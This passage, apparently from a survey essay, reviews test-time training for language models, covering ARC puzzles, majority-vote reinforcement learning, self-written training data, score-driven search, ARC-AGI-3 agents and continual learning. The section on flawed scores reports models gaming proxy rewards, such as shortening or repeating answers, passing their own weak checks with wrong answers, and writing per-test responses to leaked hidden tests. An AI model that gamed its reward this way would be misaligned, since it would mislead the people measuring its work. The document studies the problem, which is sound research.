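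The agent results also fit the distinction between copying and correcting. Only GRPO, which trains the model on whether its attempts succeeded, helped consistently. SDPO trains the model on its own interpretation of an attempt or of feedback. ARC's demonstration pairs contain true outputs, so TTT on ARC also has a source of correction.

### Why the gains on ARC are so much larger

On ARC, TTT added between 8 and 26 percentage points to models of 3 to 8 billion weights that could already read the demonstration pairs. For agents that could already read their past attempts, the best kind of weight update added 2.2 points. Hübotter's results suggest looking at model size first, but size can't explain this difference, because Mirtaheri's model, at 9 billion weights, is about as large as the ARC models. The ARChitects' models with 3 and 8 billion weights also both gained about 26 points from TTT,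 with no sign of the gain shrinking with size. The gain may shrink in larger models, but most of the evidence at those sizes comes from frozen models alone.

The novelty of the task explains more. Qwen3.5-9B could already write Python and database queries. It lacked local knowledge, such as how the apps worked or where the library kept a certain function, and it could pick that up from a past attempt. An ARC puzzle provides all the information needed to solve it, but a small model that has to write the grid immediately often fails to see what the pairs have in common. Rereading the pairs wouldn't help such a model, whereas updating its weights can change how it interprets them. This resembles the mismatch in Gozeten's theory more than a shortage of capacity on familiar material.

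How novel a task is also depends on the model. Longer reasoning greatly raised Qwen3.8-27B's ARC-AGI-2 score without changing its weights, so a model that can try several interpretations may solve a puzzle that a small model can't interpret correctly. The early ARC results probably overstate what TTT would add to a strong reasoning model, because reasoning now does part of what the update did for those small models.

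Counting only the original examples can understate how much a model trains. Variants can turn three ARC pairs into nearly 200 practice tasks, and the model gets about as many updates on a single rule. The models learned nothing from Saka's four legal examples, which had no variants, but 1,024 examples did help. GRPO took eight updates per task, or about 176 over the 22 code library tasks, which is about as much training as an ARC system does on one puzzle.

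Mirtaheri's agent also had a harder task than an ARC system does. An ARC system trains on examples of the same rule it must apply next, while the agent trained on one bug and then had to fix a different one. Training could help only with what the two bugs had in common, and the agent could simply read much of that information. Someone with four ordinary examples and no valid way to turn them into hundreds should probably just put them in the prompt.

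## Clear tasks with no solved examples to train on

Many narrow tasks have no solved examples. A competition mathematics problem has a definite answer, and anyone can time a program, but someone who wants that answer or a faster program has no correct output to train on. Without solved examples, a system can't build the leave-one-out tasks that TTT for ARC relies on.

Without solved examples, a gradient update still needs a loss. Researchers have computed one from similar texts in a large collection, the model's own most common answer, practice material the model writes, and the score an attempt gets when a program runs it. These signals differ mainly in whether they add information the model lacked. A signal that comes entirely from the model can help it use its knowledge more reliably, but doesn't identify the mistakes the model makes consistently.

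### Similar texts from a collection

Retrieval is the oldest substitute for solved examples, going back to Bottou and Vapnik. Hardt and Sun (2024) applied it to language models by fine-tuning them on texts similar to the one at hand. *Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues, 2025) reports that this lowers perplexity, which falls as the model gives higher probability to the tokens that come next.

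The nearest texts can be nearly identical to one another. Suppose a test question involves both compound interest and currency conversion, and the collection holds forty almost identical interest problems. A plain search may return only those. SIFT, a later selection method, balances relevance and variety, so after it has picked a few interest problems, a currency problem becomes the more useful choice. It measures similarity using the model's internal representation of each text.

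Retrieved text can contain facts the model never learned, and familiar text may also help if the model is short of capacity. But predicting text better doesn't necessarily make a model better at solving problems. The collection has to include worked solutions to teach problem-solving this way, and Hübotter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on expert solutions often made a model worse at first. The method also helps little when nothing in the collection resembles the task.

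### Agreement among the model's own answers

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use no outside text at all. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on unanswered test questions and takes its majority answer as the label. For each question, the model writes N answers ŷ_1, …, ŷ_N. If y* is the most common of them, each answer earns the reward

R(ŷ_i) = 1 if ŷ_i = y*, and 0 otherwise

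The vote uses 64 answers, and the model then trains on 32 of them with GRPO, which favours higher-scoring answers. The invented examples below use eight answers per question.

| Question | Correct answer | The model's answers | Majority | Correct rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is 15% of 80? | 12 | 12 (five times), 1.2, 15, 65 | 12 | 8 of 8 |
| A $100 price rises 20%, then falls 20%. What is it now? | 96 | 100 (five times), 96 (three times) | 100 | 0 of 8 |
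| A hard competition problem | 204 | 190 (twice), 26, 48, 72, 110, 315, 540 | 190 | 6 of 8 |

Training makes the right answer more likely on the first question. On the second, it rewards the five wrong answers and not the three right ones, so the right answer becomes less likely.

The third question illustrates what Zuo and colleagues call a "Lucky Hit". The label is wrong, but six of the eight answers are also wrong and differ from it, so they correctly receive no reward. On AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American school competition, a 7-billion-weight mathematics model's majority answer was initially right 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues offer this as a reason the method works even on problems where the majority answer is wrong.

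That can't be the whole explanation. In the third example, only wrong answers earn a reward, and training pushes the model towards 190. The same is true whenever the label is wrong, as it was for 63% of the AIME problems at the start.

Still, the same model's math scores rose a lot, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME, from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500 (500 competition-style problems), and from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC, another competition set. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

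Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, a smaller model with 1.5 billion weights solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of those at medium difficulty. That would be strange if its main limitation were mathematical ability. Its answers to the easy problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and 71.2% were right.

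On AIME, the final 40.2% is also close to the 37% that the frozen model could have scored by voting. But voting can't account for all of the improvement, because on AMC the smaller model's average single answer ended up more than 20 points above its initial majority score. The method also raised the AIME score of an 8-billion-weight reasoning model that could already write long solutions, from 51.7% to 69.2%.

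### When the majority is wrong

A vote can fail in two ways, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, treat separately. The sample may happen to miss the model's most likely answer, or that answer may be wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of m samples (m is odd) is right with probability ρ. The chance that the sampled majority differs from the model's most likely answer is at most

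exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

By this bound, a majority vote over 201 samples is wrong less than 2% of the time when ρ = 0.6, but more than 98% of the time when ρ = 0.4. In the second case, drawing more samples makes the wrong majority more stable.

Wang and colleagues make the updates more cautious when the votes are split, and their method matched or beat the strongest earlier one in 24 of 30 comparisons. The method can't detect a mistake that nearly all the answers share, because distinguishing a confident wrong majority from a confident right one requires outside information. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the right answer is especially likely to lose the vote on complex reasoning tasks.

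Repeated training makes the problem worse. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that, if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, the model ends up giving that answer every time. An update carried all the way to its optimum multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor:

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

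Here p is the probability of the majority answer, and a larger β makes each update smaller. In the price example, the wrong answer starts with a probability of 5/8. If the factor is 2, that probability reaches 98% after five updates. A real update moves it in the same direction, but only part of the way.

He and colleagues saw this when they trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, in only three cases. Training on some problems could still help with others. When they trained the model on six problems for which the rewarded answer was mostly wrong, its answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. This may be how a model can end up better than its own initial vote, since a habit that fails on one problem can help on another.

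The benefit doesn't last on a large set of problems. Across about 17,000 problems, training on votes at first matched training on the true answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. He et al. tried many settings, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Over 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. In one run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which the model's initial majority answer was nearly always wrong, and the model still improved on other mathematics tests. It can't have learned the right answers to those 32 problems, because training hardly ever rewarded them. He and colleagues suspect that a small set changes the model only locally. If so, someone with a few dozen questions runs less risk than a company that keeps training on its users' questions. However, these runs used a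 single model with 1.7 billion weights.

One repair is to be stricter about which votes count. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a label only under strict conditions and also marks some answers as wrong. This avoids training on weak majorities, but not on strong majorities that are mistaken. Another repair is to check answers with a tool, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, so that a popular wrong answer can lose. This is more promising wherever such a tool exists, because the check adds information the votes don't contain.

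### Practice material the model writes

A model can also write its own training examples. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model reads a passage, lists statements that follow from it, and trains an adapter on the passage and the list. For example, if the passage says that a bridge was the longest in the country when it opened in 1932, the model might write that no bridge in the country was longer in 1932. The model then answers test questions about the passage without seeing it.

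A second training loop teaches the model to write useful statements. The model writes several lists of statements about a passage, each list trains a separate adapter, and a program checks how well each adapted model answers questions about the passage. The model then trains on the list that helped most. Zweiger and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model, adapting it to one passage at a time or to 200 passages together.

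| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's untrained statements | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone achieved almost nothing, which agrees with Saka's results on recall. Restating the facts in several ways helped. The new information comes from the passage, and the model's restatements only make it easier to learn.

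SEAL still needs solved examples, but at an earlier stage, when its second loop uses questions with known answers. After that, the model can write statements about new passages without any questions. The base model could also understand these passages when they were in its input, so the training is worthwhile mainly when a text can't stay there. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell.

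The researchers also tested SEAL on ARC, where the model chose which task variants and training settings to use. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it learned to choose them. The test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers selected because a small model could solve them with the best hand-picked settings. ARC also supplies correct outputs, so this experiment tests whether a model can learn to configure TTT and doesn't address missing labels.

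*Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents that have to pick the right software function for a request. The program first compares the model's confidence in its two best options. If the scores are 0.48 and 0.41, the small gap suggests the model is unsure. The model then writes a similar request with an answer, trains a temporary adapter on that one example, and returns to the original request. If the scores are 0.90 and 0.05, the model answers without training.

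This raised accuracy on four benchmarks by 4.3 to 6.1 points. Acikgoz and colleagues think the training brings out knowledge that the model has but doesn't normally use. That seems right, because the example contains nothing from outside the model. But the model may write a wrong answer to its own practice request, and the confidence test skips every case in which the model is confident but wrong.

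In a variant of the method, a stronger model writes the examples, which improved results further on complicated requests such as long conversations. This brings in outside knowledge, but a user with access to a stronger model could often ask it for the answer directly. Acikgoz and colleagues also put the generated example into the prompt instead of training on it, and recommend this when training isn't practical.

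### A score from running the attempt

Running a program gives a model information it may not be able to work out for itself, such as how many microseconds the program takes on a particular graphics processor. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) use scores of this kind to train a model on a single hard problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, keeps the best solution from the whole run, so the model doesn't need to do well on average or become good at anything else.

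One of their problems, from the mathematician Paul Erdős, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that the most common difference between a member of one set and a member of the other occurs as few times as possible. As n grows, that minimum count divided by n approaches a constant whose exact value is unknown. Any valid step function describing how one set is spread out gives a proven upper limit on the constant. The model writes code that searches for a step function. A program then runs the code and calculates the limit, and a smaller limit earns a higher reward.

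A run has 50 training steps with 512 attempts in each. Most attempts start from an earlier solution, chosen by a rule that favours starting points with good results but keeps returning to neglected ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning would maximise the average reward. TTT-Discover maximises

J = log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the reward and a larger β gives more weight to the best attempts. Suppose one strategy always earns 0.6, while another earns 0.5 nine times out of ten and 0.9 the tenth time. The cautious strategy has the better average, 0.60 against 0.54. With β = 10, J is 6.0 for the cautious strategy and about 6.8 for the risky one, so training favours the one that sometimes produces an exceptional result.

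Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and compared the trained version with 25,600 independent attempts by the frozen one.

| Problem | Best human result | Frozen, independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdős limit (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| Graphics-processor program, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
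| Programming contest on fishing-net design (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The comparison favors training because the frozen model's attempts couldn't build on one another. A further test on the graphics-processor program varied training and building on earlier attempts separately, using the researchers' own timing.

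| Training | Starts from earlier solutions | Best time in microseconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 5,352 |
| Yes | No | 5,274 |
| No | Yes | 2,061 |
| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |

When training could build on earlier solutions, it cut the time by another 42% and beat the best human program, but it achieved almost nothing without them. The objective also mattered, since training on the average reward reached only 1,986 microseconds, barely better than no training. These are single runs of one task, but they are good evidence that weight updates can improve on a strong search with a frozen model.

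A better frozen model might have closed the gap. In a second programming contest, an agent built on commercial models scored within 0.005% of TTT-Discover. AlphaEvolve, which prompts frozen models to improve earlier programs, kept its record on one of the mathematical inequalities. *CURIO* (2026) extends test-time learning and applies it to seven problems of this type, most of them mathematical. It gives any invalid candidate a reward of zero.

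The method needs a score that rises gradually as attempts improve. If the only result is pass or fail and all 512 attempts fail, they all earn the same reward, so training can't favor the better ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the most important direction for future work is problems with rare or pass-or-fail rewards, along with problems that no program can check.

### Practice on related problems

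A model that never solves the target problem may still learn from related problems that it sometimes solves. Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues collected about 265,000 problems in mathematics, programming and general reasoning, each with an automatic check. SIFT picks around 1,000 that suit the target, and the model trains on them with GRPO. This training requires only a pass or fail result for each attempt, so the problems don't need worked solutions.

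Practice on problems chosen for the target raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, from 31.3% to 46.6% across seven benchmarks. The same amount of practice on randomly chosen problems raised it to 42.2%, so most of the gain came from practising checkable problems at all, which a developer could do before release. Choosing the problems for the target added 4.4 points. All the trained scores are a little too high because Hübotter and colleagues report each run's highest test score.

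After this practice, the share of AIME 2025 problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 40% to 62%, so the practice did more than make its usual answers more consistent. We would expect this, because the checks carry information about right and wrong answers that the model didn't have.

The main experiments limited the model's answers to about 8,000 tokens and switched off its longer reasoning mode. With that mode on and a limit of 30,000 tokens, the frozen model did about as well as the trained one in several areas, though worse on MATH-500 (77% against 85%). So the frozen model could already do some of what the trained model learned from practice when it was allowed to reason for longer.

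*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks training signals by strength, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. It reports that stronger signals go with larger demonstrated improvements. Hübotter and colleagues' results in mathematics fit this pattern for Qwen3-8B, which scored 59.2% after checked practice and 52.6% after training on its own votes. A newer, stronger model with 4 billion weights did better with votes, scoring 69.5% against 64.8% after checked practice. The voting method trained directly on the test questions, and this model's votes were probably right more often, so they could help more than reliable checks on other problems.

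### Training towards a flawed score

All these methods, except fine-tuning on plain text, need a reward that measures the goal well. For the Erdős problem, the reward is essentially the goal, because a valid step function proves a bound that anyone can check by calculation. Most scores leave out part of the goal, so training can raise the score without making progress on the part left out.

He and colleagues compared several rewards based on a model's confidence, not on whether its answer was right. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Every extra token lowers the product, so the model learned to write answers that were too short. Others rewarded low average uncertainty across tokens, and the model learned to repeat itself because repeated text is easy to predict.

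They also let a model check its own work on an arithmetic puzzle that asks for an expression equal to a target number. Checking an expression is much easier than finding one, so the check can be useful even when the same model does it. Early in training, the checks became less accurate as the model found wrong answers that passed them. Their accuracy then recovered, and the true success rate rose throughout. The task was well suited to self-checking, since a wrong sum is easy to detect.

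Even a program that grades answers exactly can check the wrong thing. Hübotter and colleagues found that a standard evaluation of two programming benchmarks had included some, and often all, of the hidden tests in the prompt as examples. A model could pass by writing a separate response for each test, without solving the general problem. They removed the examples before running their experiments. Otherwise, reinforcement learning might have rewarded the model for doing this.

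Two of TTT-Discover's successes were also judged by scores that omit qualities users care about. Its fast graphics-processor program stores some numbers at lower precision. The competition's organisers allowed this but warned that it could make the program unstable in full use. For the cell data, the method added steps aimed directly at the benchmark's error measure. Eric Sun, a biologist who reviewed the result, noted that better scores on such measures may not lead to new biological insight and recommended testing the method on tasks that matter to biologists.

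A search with frozen weights can also exploit a flawed score. On the cell data, such a search scored 0.70, almost the same as TTT-Discover's 0.71. A person can inspect a single program or step function before using it, but it is much harder to inspect a changed model that will answer other questions.

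## Tasks whose goal, limits or test of success are not fixed

Nobody knows the exact constant in the Erdős problem, but anyone can check a proposed bound on it. A company that wants "better support replies" has no such test, because nobody there has decided what "better" means. Suppose a customer writes that a birthday present is nine days late and the party is on Saturday. One draft reply apologises and gives the tracking number. Another promises an overnight replacement, which would cost the company $40. The customer would prefer the second draft, the finance department might prefer the first, and more computing can't settle which is better.

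Before test-time training can start, someone has to choose the training examples, decide which altered copies of them are still valid, and pick a loss or score that shows when the model has learned the task. On ARC, the benchmark's designers and entrants settled all of this before any test puzzle arrived.

A frozen model faces the same uncertainty but can start work with fewer decisions made. It can draft a reply from its general knowledge of what customers and companies usually want, or ask the manager whether speed or cost matters more. Its guess may be wrong, but the manager can correct it by adding a sentence to the prompt.

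### Which examples belong in the dataset

The company may have 50,000 old replies, and the filter it uses to pick good ones also sets the model's goal, whether or not the person who writes the filter notices. Customers probably give high ratings to agents who grant refunds, so a model trained on highly rated replies would learn to be generous with refunds. If the company keeps the replies that ended the conversation, it will include some that made the customer give up.

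Experienced agents could choose the examples by hand, which lets them convey preferences they can't easily put into words. Training on examples did help Akyürek and colleagues' model with conventions of this kind, such as judging sarcasm, but each of their examples had an agreed answer. Support agents may disagree, and ordinary training doesn't resolve the disagreement. Suppose that, in the same situation, six of the ten chosen replies offer a refund and four refuse. If p is the model's probability of offering one, the usual loss is

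−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.6. The trained model would offer refunds to 60% of such customers, more or less at random. No agent wanted that policy.

### Which changes preserve the task

The late birthday present has few changes that are as safe as rotating or recolouring an ARC puzzle.

| Change to the customer's message | Should the reply change? |
| --- | --- |
| A different name | Only the name |
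| One day late instead of nine | Probably, since compensation may be excessive |
| An asthma inhaler instead of a present | Yes, because the delay could be dangerous |
| A customer in Germany instead of Ohio | Perhaps, because consumer law differs |
| The same facts in an angrier tone | Managers may disagree |

A language model can write a thousand versions of the message in a minute. Identifying the versions that the original reply still fits requires the reason that reply was right, which the example alone doesn't contain. Training on versions that the reply doesn't fit would teach the model to ignore details that matter.

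### When the model has learned the task

The company could hold back 50 approved replies, much as ARC's leave-one-out tasks hold back an output, and check how closely the model reproduces them. But the company asked for better replies, and this test would only measure similarity to the old ones.

Managers can write down criteria and have a language model score each draft against them. Suppose the scores out of ten for the two drafts are as follows:

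| Criterion | Tracking number | Overnight replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solves the customer's problem | 4 | 9 |
| Keeps costs down | 9 | 3 |
| Is polite and clear | 8 | 8 |

If solving the problem counts for half the total and the other two criteria for a quarter each, the replacement scores 7.25 and the tracking number 6.25. If cost counts for half instead, the tracking number scores 7.5 and the replacement 5.75. Written criteria are useful because they make this disagreement visible, but somebody still has to choose the weights. The scoring model also needs broad knowledge to judge whether a reply solves a problem, so a small network trained without internet text would depend on a pretrained model to score its replies. The network could learn to exploit that model's mistakes, as with any flawed score.

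Another approach is to let the model write drafts, have agents edit them, and train the model on the edits. A standard form of this is DAgger (Ross et al., 2011), in which a student model acts, a teacher shows what it would have done in the situations the student reached, and the student trains on those corrections before acting again. The corrections cover the student's own mistakes, which a collection of expert work may never contain. They also come from real messages, so nobody has to decide in advance which examples to include.

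When a support agent edits a model's draft reply, the edit rarely shows why the agent made it. If the agent deletes a refund offer, the amount may have been too high, the customer may not have qualified, or the agent may have disliked the wording. The model can't infer from the deletion which similar replies should change too. A drop in the number of edits doesn't necessarily mean the drafts are improving, because busy agents may have stopped reading them carefully.

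### ARC-AGI-3: games that hide their rules and goals

The ARC-AGI-3 games test part of this problem. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours and has up to seven actions, with no instructions, list of objects or stated goal. On one level of a public game called LS20, the player has to discover by acting that it must rotate a symbol it carries and reach a target, and that refuelling stations work only once. Each of the 25 public games has six to ten levels, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones.

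Unlike the support manager, the game designers know exactly what counts as success, and the player can see when it reaches a new level. The games therefore test whether a system can find a goal the designers have already set, but not whether it can choose sensibly when people want different things.

The score rewards players who find the goal quickly. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gives the formula. If a first-time human baseline needs h actions for level l and the system needs a, the level's score is

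S_l = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

and the score for a game of n levels, of which the system completes the first k, is

E = min(1 + … + k, Σ l × S_l) / (1 + … + n)

Unfinished levels add nothing to the score. In a game shortened to three levels, a system that takes twice the human baseline number of actions on the first, matches the baseline on the second and fails the third scores (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 1)/6, or 37.5%. Thinking and running code don't count as actions, so a system that works out the rules from a few actions scores higher than one that learns by trying everything. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

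### Scores with and without retained reasoning

Commercial models' scores depend heavily on what information is carried over between moves. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes and a limited record of recent play. When OpenAI examined this setup in July, it found that the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The alternative setup, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, keeps the reasoning and summarises long conversations. It is unrelated to the adapters used in TTT and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

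| Model | Games | Standard setup | Reasoning retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 results as reported | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 results as reported | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 results as reported | 81.2% | Not reported |

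The December figures come from Faisal. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They are the best result in each setup and use different reasoning settings. At the same "high" setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% without its earlier reasoning and 99.9% with it. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

This is strong evidence that a frozen model can learn an unfamiliar game, including its goal, from its own record of play. The same model with the same weights scored 45 points lower when it had to work out the game again after every move. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra represented the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of the game. This approach resembles program search on ARC-AGI-2, except that the model has to choose its own experiments.

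The low early scores also had a visual cause. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that use short strings to imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level without instructions. The copies weren't exact, because some of the original logic is spatial, but the result suggests that models could discover hidden rules well before their ARC-AGI-3 scores showed it.

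### How the competition entries learned

Entrants in the 2026 competition had to run an open model for nine hours on one graphics card, with no internet connection. The winner of the first milestone prize, in June, scored 1.21%, according to Banwait's comparison. Tufa Labs eventually won the contest with 72.56%, and Fields Model came second. The $700,000 Grand Prize remains unclaimed.

Frieder describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Each agent tests its ideas about a game with short batches of actions, then writes the confirmed rules, the rejected ideas and any reusable scripts to files. These files carry over when the model's context fills up and a new one starts. The system doesn't train any weights on the test games and has no learned policy for exploring. One submission does change its weights after six hours, but only by loading a second set that the team had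 trained beforehand with reinforcement learning.

Tufa's June entry, the Duck, also wrote and ran Python as it played. It used a Qwen model with 27 billion weights and deleted its oldest messages so that it could keep playing. ARC Prize reports that hand-made tools hurt its performance and that the gains came from better base models and image input. The second and third entries gave a Gemma model pictures of the board and kept a running record of the model's reflections. ARC Prize mentions no weight updates during play in any of the three.

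Outside the contest, several groups had commercial models write each game's rules as a program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, which tests such a program against the record of past moves and then uses it to plan. The 99% is somewhat inflated because the team used a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. The later paper, *Schema* (2026), offers a better comparison, in which Schema cleared all 25 public games and ordinary coding setups with the same two commercial models cleared 14 and 15. On one level, Schema needed 279 actions, while a version that kept its theory in prose needed 1,219.

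Code has an advantage over prose here because an agent can run it against old moves without making new ones. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an early agent that kept its memory in prose and condensed 2,416 entries to 106. Its successor kept most of its memory as scripts. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), agents saved executable models for 22 of the 25 public games, and the version with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% for less than $20 per game.

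### Whether any strong entry updated its weights

At least one entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, Vision - Continual Learning v1 from May 2026, is a self-described "multimodal agent with continual-learning weights carried across games and levels". It scored 63.1% on the public games for $4,788, or about $190 per game, which was a high score at the time. Two months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the same games in the standard setup.

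The description omits what trained the weights and how the agent would have scored without the updates. The public games are also the easiest to tune a system on. By July, Schema had passed this score with fixed weights on the same games, so the entry shows at most that weight updates can be part of a good system.

An earlier winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, also learned by updating its weights. It won the 2025 preview contest with 12.58%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. During play, it trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, and concentrated on those. The approach did very badly once the organisers began to score efficiency, because a network that starts with no knowledge of games needs many actions to learn from. Under the later formula, a system that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% of the credit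 for a level.

Training doesn't require extra actions, because a program can train repeatedly on recorded moves, as Onoda and colleagues' WARC did. But WARC predicts frames and doesn't choose actions, so nobody has yet shown that its updates would help a strong player. Faisal doesn't report whether the final winners trained on the games.

### When to keep an update and when to discard it

A support desk gets questions about late parcels every day, new products bring new questions, and the refund rules change. The standard form of test-time training (TTT) avoids the difficulties this creates by resetting the model after each task. But resetting also erases everything the model learned, so it needs the same training again for the next question about a late parcel.

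Keeping the updates creates the problem of catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task destroys an old skill. *CGaLore* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, describes the usual form of the problem, in which training on each task starts from the weights left by the last one, and the data from earlier tasks is no longer available or would take too many resources to reuse. The one-weight model from the first section shows how forgetting happens. Trained fully on x = 2, y = 6, it reaches w = 3. If the next task has x = 2, y = 2, the right weight is 1. One step at the old learning rate moves the weight from 3 to 2.2 and raises the loss on the first task from 0 to 1.28. Full training on the second task would raise that loss to 8, its value before any training.

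A large network has more capacity, and tasks that depend on different weights or need similar changes don't have to conflict. But interference seems to occur on ARC, where VARC did worse when it trained on all the test puzzles together.

One compromise is to save a separate adapter for each task and load it when the task returns. *Microfitting* (2026) proposes caching test-time training in this way for continual learning. Separate adapters can't overwrite one another, but the system has to recognise which task a message belongs to, and a single customer message about a late parcel, a wrong charge and a broken lamp fits three adapters.

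In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), an agent keeps its files for a whole ARC-AGI-3 game but never carries them into the next one, which is the same policy as resetting an adapter. When the refund period changes from 30 days to 14, a person can find the old line in a file and edit it, which isn't possible with an adapter.

Most research on updating weights during use doesn't test any of this. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), for example, presents its fast-weight method as a step towards continual learning, but its main results are on long texts of up to 128,000 tokens. A proper test has to bring old tasks back after a gap, include new ones, and measure what the model could do before it learned each task. *Delta N-gram* (2026) makes that last measurement for a single memory that passes through word-formation tasks in seven languages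 without a reset.

### What Continual-ARC measured

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) builds such a test from ARC puzzles. Its main stream contains 200 puzzle inputs drawn from 25 tasks. About four tasks are active at a time, each for roughly three inputs, and a task is then absent for about thirty inputs before it may return. RE-ARC's generators supply a new input every time, so a learner can reuse a stored rule but not a stored answer.

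The learner pays one point for each wrong answer and one for each demonstration pair it requests, up to eight of each. Failing costs all 16 points. A learner that asks for three pairs, gives one wrong answer and then succeeds has used 4/16, or 25%, of its budget. Lenton and colleagues also run the same learner with its memory wiped before every input. If U₀ is the average budget used with the wipes and U the average without them, the share saved is

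S = (U₀ − U)/U₀

After the stream, they freeze the learner and measure S on new inputs from the 25 tasks, to test memory, and on 100 unseen tasks, to test whether practice made the learner better at ARC in general.

One study compared several ways for Qwen3.5-9B to learn. For the weight updates, it used DAgger with a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, as the teacher, and trained one adapter on the teacher's corrections throughout the stream.

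| What Qwen carried forward | Saved on the 25 tasks | Saved on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own notes | Nothing measurable | Nothing measurable |
| GLM's notes, with expert guidance for both models | 34% | Nothing measurable |
| A copy of every demonstration pair it bought | 37% | Nothing measurable |
| One checked program per task | 65% | Nothing measurable |
| An adapter trained on GLM's corrections | 57% | 29% |

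Weight updates were the only method that helped with new tasks. This is the best evidence so far that they can transfer something between tasks that notes don't. The single adapter still saved 57% on tasks from the whole stream, including some that hadn't appeared for a long time, so forgetting can't have been severe. But Lenton and colleagues didn't train a separate adapter for each task, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the tasks interfered with each other.

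Part of the 29% came from learning to operate the software. Untrained Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new tasks in the agent software and 31 in a simple question-and-answer loop. After training, it solved 47 to 52 in repeated tests. The teacher also had expert guidance that the student did not. Giving that guidance to the untrained student raised its score to only 22 to 33, so the adapter learned more than the guidance contained.

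The notes did badly partly because GLM often wasn't shown the relevant ones. When it played on its own, GLM wrote down a rule for every task, but the software showed it only six entries at a time and chose them before the next task was known. GLM saw the relevant rule on 40 of 154 occasions. When Lenton and colleagues told it to write, check, store and reuse a program for each task, GLM saved 74% on familiar tasks. The same guidance raised the saving to between 62% and 72% for another model, GPT-6 Luna, in three agent systems. The guidance did not measurably help with new tasks.

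For a company, the main limitation is that the method needs a stronger model as a teacher. The teacher, GLM, could already solve nearly all of the stream's puzzles with guidance, so a company with access to GLM might simply use it. The adapter is worthwhile if the smaller model is much cheaper to run. Lenton and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and self-distillation, which don't need a stronger teacher, but neither worked.

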